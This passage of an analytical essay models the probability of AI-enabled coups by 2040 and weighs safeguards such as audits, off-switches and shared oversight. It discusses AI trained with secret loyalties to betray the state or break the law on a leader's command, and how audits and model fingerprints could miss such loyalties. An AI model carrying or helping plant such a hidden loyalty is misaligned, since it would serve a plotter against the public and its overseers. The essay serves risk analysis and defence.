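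The same consideration can make one step less likely and another more likely. When the interviewer objected that armed forces are slow to buy new technology, Hadshar said this worried her more than it reassured her. An army that buys slowly doesn't get into the habit of vetting AI, and may then buy a lot of it in a hurry. She pointed out that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years. An estimator who accepts this should lower their estimate of the chance that the army has many autonomous systems by 2040, but raise their estimate of the chance that any it does have are badly designed.

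Hadshar also gave a reason to check whether every route depends on the same shared condition. A president who puts loyal AI into the armed forces doesn't need one company to be far ahead of the rest, or AI that improves itself explosively. Suppose there is a 60% chance of AI good enough for his plot, and a 40% chance of the more advanced AI that the other routes need. In the extra 20% of futures, the only risk is the president's 9%, which raises the total from 6.9% to 8.7%. Someone who based the shared condition on the most demanding route would miss this added risk.

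### When the inputs are uncertain

Nobody knows whether the chance that a secret loyalty gets past the auditors is 5%, 30% or 55%. One way to handle this is to give each input a range of values, calculate the total many times with different combinations, and look at the spread of results. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used this method on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens if the universe should contain many civilisations. They found that the average number of civilisations can be enormous even when a large share of the plausible combinations contain no civilisation but ours.

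In 2022 a health economist applied the same method to Carlsmith's chain for AI takeover. The economist asked 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk for a probability for each step. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. The economist then built 5,000 artificial forecasts, each made by taking the answer for each step from a randomly chosen respondent and multiplying the answers together. Just over half were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or more. The headline estimate was 1.6%, calculated as the geometric mean of odds, which gives a lot of weight to very low results.

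Chains produce many low results because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Six steps at 60% each give 4.7%. Lowering one step to 10% reduces the total to 0.8%, a sixth of what it was, while raising one to 100% increases the total to 7.8%, less than double. So a few respondents who think a particular step is very unlikely have a large effect on the typical forecast.

However, the probability to use for a bet is the ordinary average of the 5,000 forecasts, about 9.6%, rather than 1.6%. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, depending on facts nobody knows yet. Out of 200 possible futures, we would expect one catastrophe among the 100 with the low risk and 19 among the 100 with the high risk. That makes 20 in 200, or 10%, whereas the average based on odds is under 5%. The typical result is still useful for planning, since a government might want one policy for a low-risk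 world and another for a high-risk world.

Taking each answer from a different person also changes the result, because it assumes that someone optimistic about one step is no more likely than anyone else to be optimistic about the next. Multiplying each respondent's own answers together instead gives an ordinary average of about 17% and an average based on odds of 2.3%. The economist considered the difference tolerable, given how uncertain everything else was.

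Much the same happens with the invented coup figures. Suppose every input has two equally likely values with the same average as before, so that 40% becomes 10% or 70%, 30% becomes 5% or 55%, 50% becomes 10% or 90%, and 60% becomes 25% or 95%. If errors in one input are unrelated to errors in the others, the secret-loyalty chain still averages 1.8%, but its median is only about 0.2%. The one combination in 16 with all four inputs high gives 19% and accounts for two-thirds of the average.

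The three routes together still average 6.9%, with a median of about 3%. The average is a little over twice the median, compared with about eight times for the single chain, because the total stays high when one route turns out to be unlikely but another doesn't. A chain's median is so low partly because there is no alternative route when one step fails.

Correlated errors matter even more. Suppose the ten inputs are either all at their low values, as an optimist would say, or all at their high values, as a pessimist would say. The secret-loyalty chain then averages 9.5% and the three routes average 25%. An estimator's mistakes about different steps are probably correlated, which is easy to overlook when debating whether two routes are independent.

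Several critics of the economist's essay thought that Carlsmith's six steps biased the answer downwards. One expected that the same survey with a list of routes would overestimate the risk just as badly. The economist told another critic that people who favour separate routes should publish a model instead of arguing that chains are inherently biased. The literature search behind the essay had found only Carlsmith's chain, with his own numbers and those of ten reviewers. The request is fair, and the table of three routes shows that such a model can fit on one page.

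The essay's main advice was to put more effort into finding out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world. In the coup example, the most informative fact would be whether the AI arrives in time. The total is 12.1% if that has a 70% chance and 1.7% if it has a 10% chance. Among the steps on the routes, the most informative is whether the armed forces will field enough machines that put the president's orders above the law. The total is 9.6% if that has a 55% chance and 4.2% if it has a 5% chance. Learning whether audits can catch a planted loyalty makes less difference, with the total ranging from 8.2% to 5.6%.

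### What a safeguard is worth

If a coup depends on a single chain of steps, blocking any one step removes the whole risk. With three independent routes, completely closing the secret-loyalty route only reduces the total from 6.9% to 5.3%, because the president and the group with exclusive access could still attempt a coup. Halving the probability of the shared condition reduces the total more, from 6.9% to 3.5%.

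How much a safeguard lowers the risk also depends on how far the routes overlap. Closing the secret-loyalty route lowers the total risk by 1.8 points if the three routes never work in the same future, and by about 1.6 if they are independent. If they overlap completely, closing it doesn't lower the risk at all, because the president could have taken power in every future where the secret-loyalty route works. Before recommending a safeguard against one kind of plotter, an estimator should therefore ask who else could take power in the futures where that plotter would have succeeded.

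Halving the chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives by 2040 would require slowing its development greatly, and some of the reduction in risk would come only from postponing a coup until after 2040. Most proposed safeguards act on the steps instead, including the rules that Davidson and colleagues match to particular kinds of coup. Six of their eight rules act on the routes in this example, and a seventh acts on all the routes indirectly.

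| Rule | Route in the example | Total if the route becomes half as likely | Total if the route closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several people share control of military AI | Head of state | 5.3% | 3.6% |
| AI refuses to help plant secret loyalties; several AI projects supply the military | Secret loyalties | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| Defenders use the best hacking AI to secure critical systems; government oversees AI weapons research | Exclusive access | 6.1% | 5.2% |
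| AI follows the law | All three, in principle | 3.6% if all three become half as likely | Not applicable |

The rule about sharing strategic AI widely would help potential opponents on every route, so it would mostly reduce the chance of success at the last step. The remaining rule, that government AI should not serve partisan interests, looks worthless in this example only because it guards against the gradual dismantling of democracy, which none of the three routes includes. Anyone who ranks safeguards with a model should first check which kinds of coup the model leaves out.

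Training AI to follow the law looks like the best single rule, and Hadshar is also enthusiastic about it for government systems. But the table probably overstates its effect. A chief executive who trains an AI to betray the state will also train it to break the law when he asks, so the rule does much less against secret loyalties than against a president who relies on openly deployed machines. If it halves the risk from the other two routes and doesn't reduce the risk from secret loyalties, the total is 4.4%. Davidson and colleagues add that planting a secret loyalty may not itself be illegal, so AI that merely follows the law could help with it. They also admit that nobody knows how an AI should interpret the law when authorities disagree about what it requires, which is a situation a president attempting a coup would try to create.

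Their proposals against secret loyalties start inside the company. Separate teams would control different stages of development, several people would review all the code, and the company would store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places so that anyone could check whether somebody had changed it later. The fingerprint would reveal tampering after training, but not a loyalty added during training. To find one of those, auditors need the training data, and ideally the code that produced it and the records of who changed what. All of these measures have to work against the most senior people in the company, who can usually demand exceptions.

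A powerful plotter might remove a safeguard. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but think safeguards could still prevent most coup attempts, because many plotters would be opportunists. The share of successful coups prevented could be smaller, though, if opportunists succeed less often than determined plotters. Suppose opportunists make 70 of every 100 attempts and succeed in 40% of them, while determined plotters make the other 30 and succeed in 80%. Opportunists then carry out 28 successful coups and determined plotters 24. A safeguard that stops every opportunist and no determined plotter prevents 70% of the attempts but only 54% of the coups.

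Davidson and colleagues expect leaders to find it harder to justify removing a security measure if it barely slows researchers down. They also favour safeguards that one party can't remove alone, such as terms of service in a contract between an AI company and the government. A president could still press the company to agree to a change, so this protection is stronger when several companies supply the government and their refusals would be public.

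### Safeguards that move the risk to someone else

The calculations so far assume that closing one route leaves the others unchanged. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that some measures against power grabs might only shift the chance of success from one actor to another. One of her examples is audits for secret loyalties, which could stop a company head from staging a coup but would also stop a well-meaning company from hiding a way to disable its systems in case the government used them to seize power. Another is government oversight of AI companies, which makes a coup by a company less likely but makes it easier for officials to abuse their position.

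In the invented example, suppose audits halve the probability of the secret-loyalty route, which reduces the total from 6.9% to 6.1%. Suppose they also make the president more likely to win at the last step, because no company can switch off his machines. If his chance at that step rises from 60% to 70%, the total is 6.7%, and most of the benefit is lost. If his chance rises above about 74%, the audits make a coup more likely overall. Displacement is a weaker objection to better audits. If they closed the secret-loyalty route completely, the president's chance would have to rise to about 87% before the total got worse.

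This is also an argument for pairing audits with something that restrains the president. People can stop military robots without building a secret loyalty into them. Davidson and colleagues suggest a remote off-switch under human control that is separate from the neural network, so that it would still work if the AI had been trained to ignore it. It is hard to decide who should hold the switch. A company head could use it to disable the army at the start of his own coup, and a president would never use it against himself. If a court or several officials from different branches had to agree before anyone could use it, it could be used against either of them, but it might also work too slowly in a war.

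Oversight has a similar solution. A company that has to open its systems to the president's appointees gives the president more information and influence. If it also has to open them to legislators from all the major parties, the president's opponents learn the same things at the same time. Davidson and colleagues recommend this, and Hadshar would like the legislature and the courts to have AI as good as the executive's. If only one of two government oversight schemes includes the president's opponents, an estimator should give the two schemes different effects on the president's route.

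The biggest shift would come from merging AI development into one national project. Davidson and colleagues think this could raise the risk on several routes at once. No outsider would understand the project's systems well enough to check them for secret loyalties, and without competitors, the project would have less reason to share its best AI. In the example, if centralisation raised the chance that a loyalty spreads to the military from 30% to 50%, and the chance that a few people keep a large lead from 40% to 60%, the total would rise from 6.9% to 8.8%.

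The paper also lists benefits, including better security and less racing between developers. If less racing delayed the AI enough to reduce the shared condition from 40% to 30%, the total would be 6.6%, slightly lower than without the project. The case for a national project therefore depends on whether it would delay the AI. A government that merged its companies to get ahead of China would probably not want a delay, and the project would then raise the risk on two of the three routes without lowering the shared condition.

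An international project could spread control among several countries, but a single committee might still end up running all of it. According to Qureshi's written summary of her interview with Hadshar, Hadshar is generally worried about international bodies that bring all AI development into one institution. Hadshar and her colleague Will MacAskill prefer a model based on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up to run communications satellites. In their version, an international body would contract with several competing developers. Rival companies could then still check one another's systems, and no single government would choose which of them got the work.

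Hadshar leans towards measures that help against many kinds of power concentration, especially ones that help people understand what is going on, such as AI tools for checking facts and forecasting, and better access to AI for investigative journalists. In the example, these would mostly act on the last step of each route, where a plotter needs others to be confused or passive, but they would also reveal some plots earlier. If they cut the risk from every route by a quarter, the total would fall from 6.9% to 5.3%, the same reduction as eliminating the risk from the secret-loyalty route. But as she acknowledges, tools that help people coordinate can also help plotters, so the effect of even a broad measure has to be estimated separately for each route.
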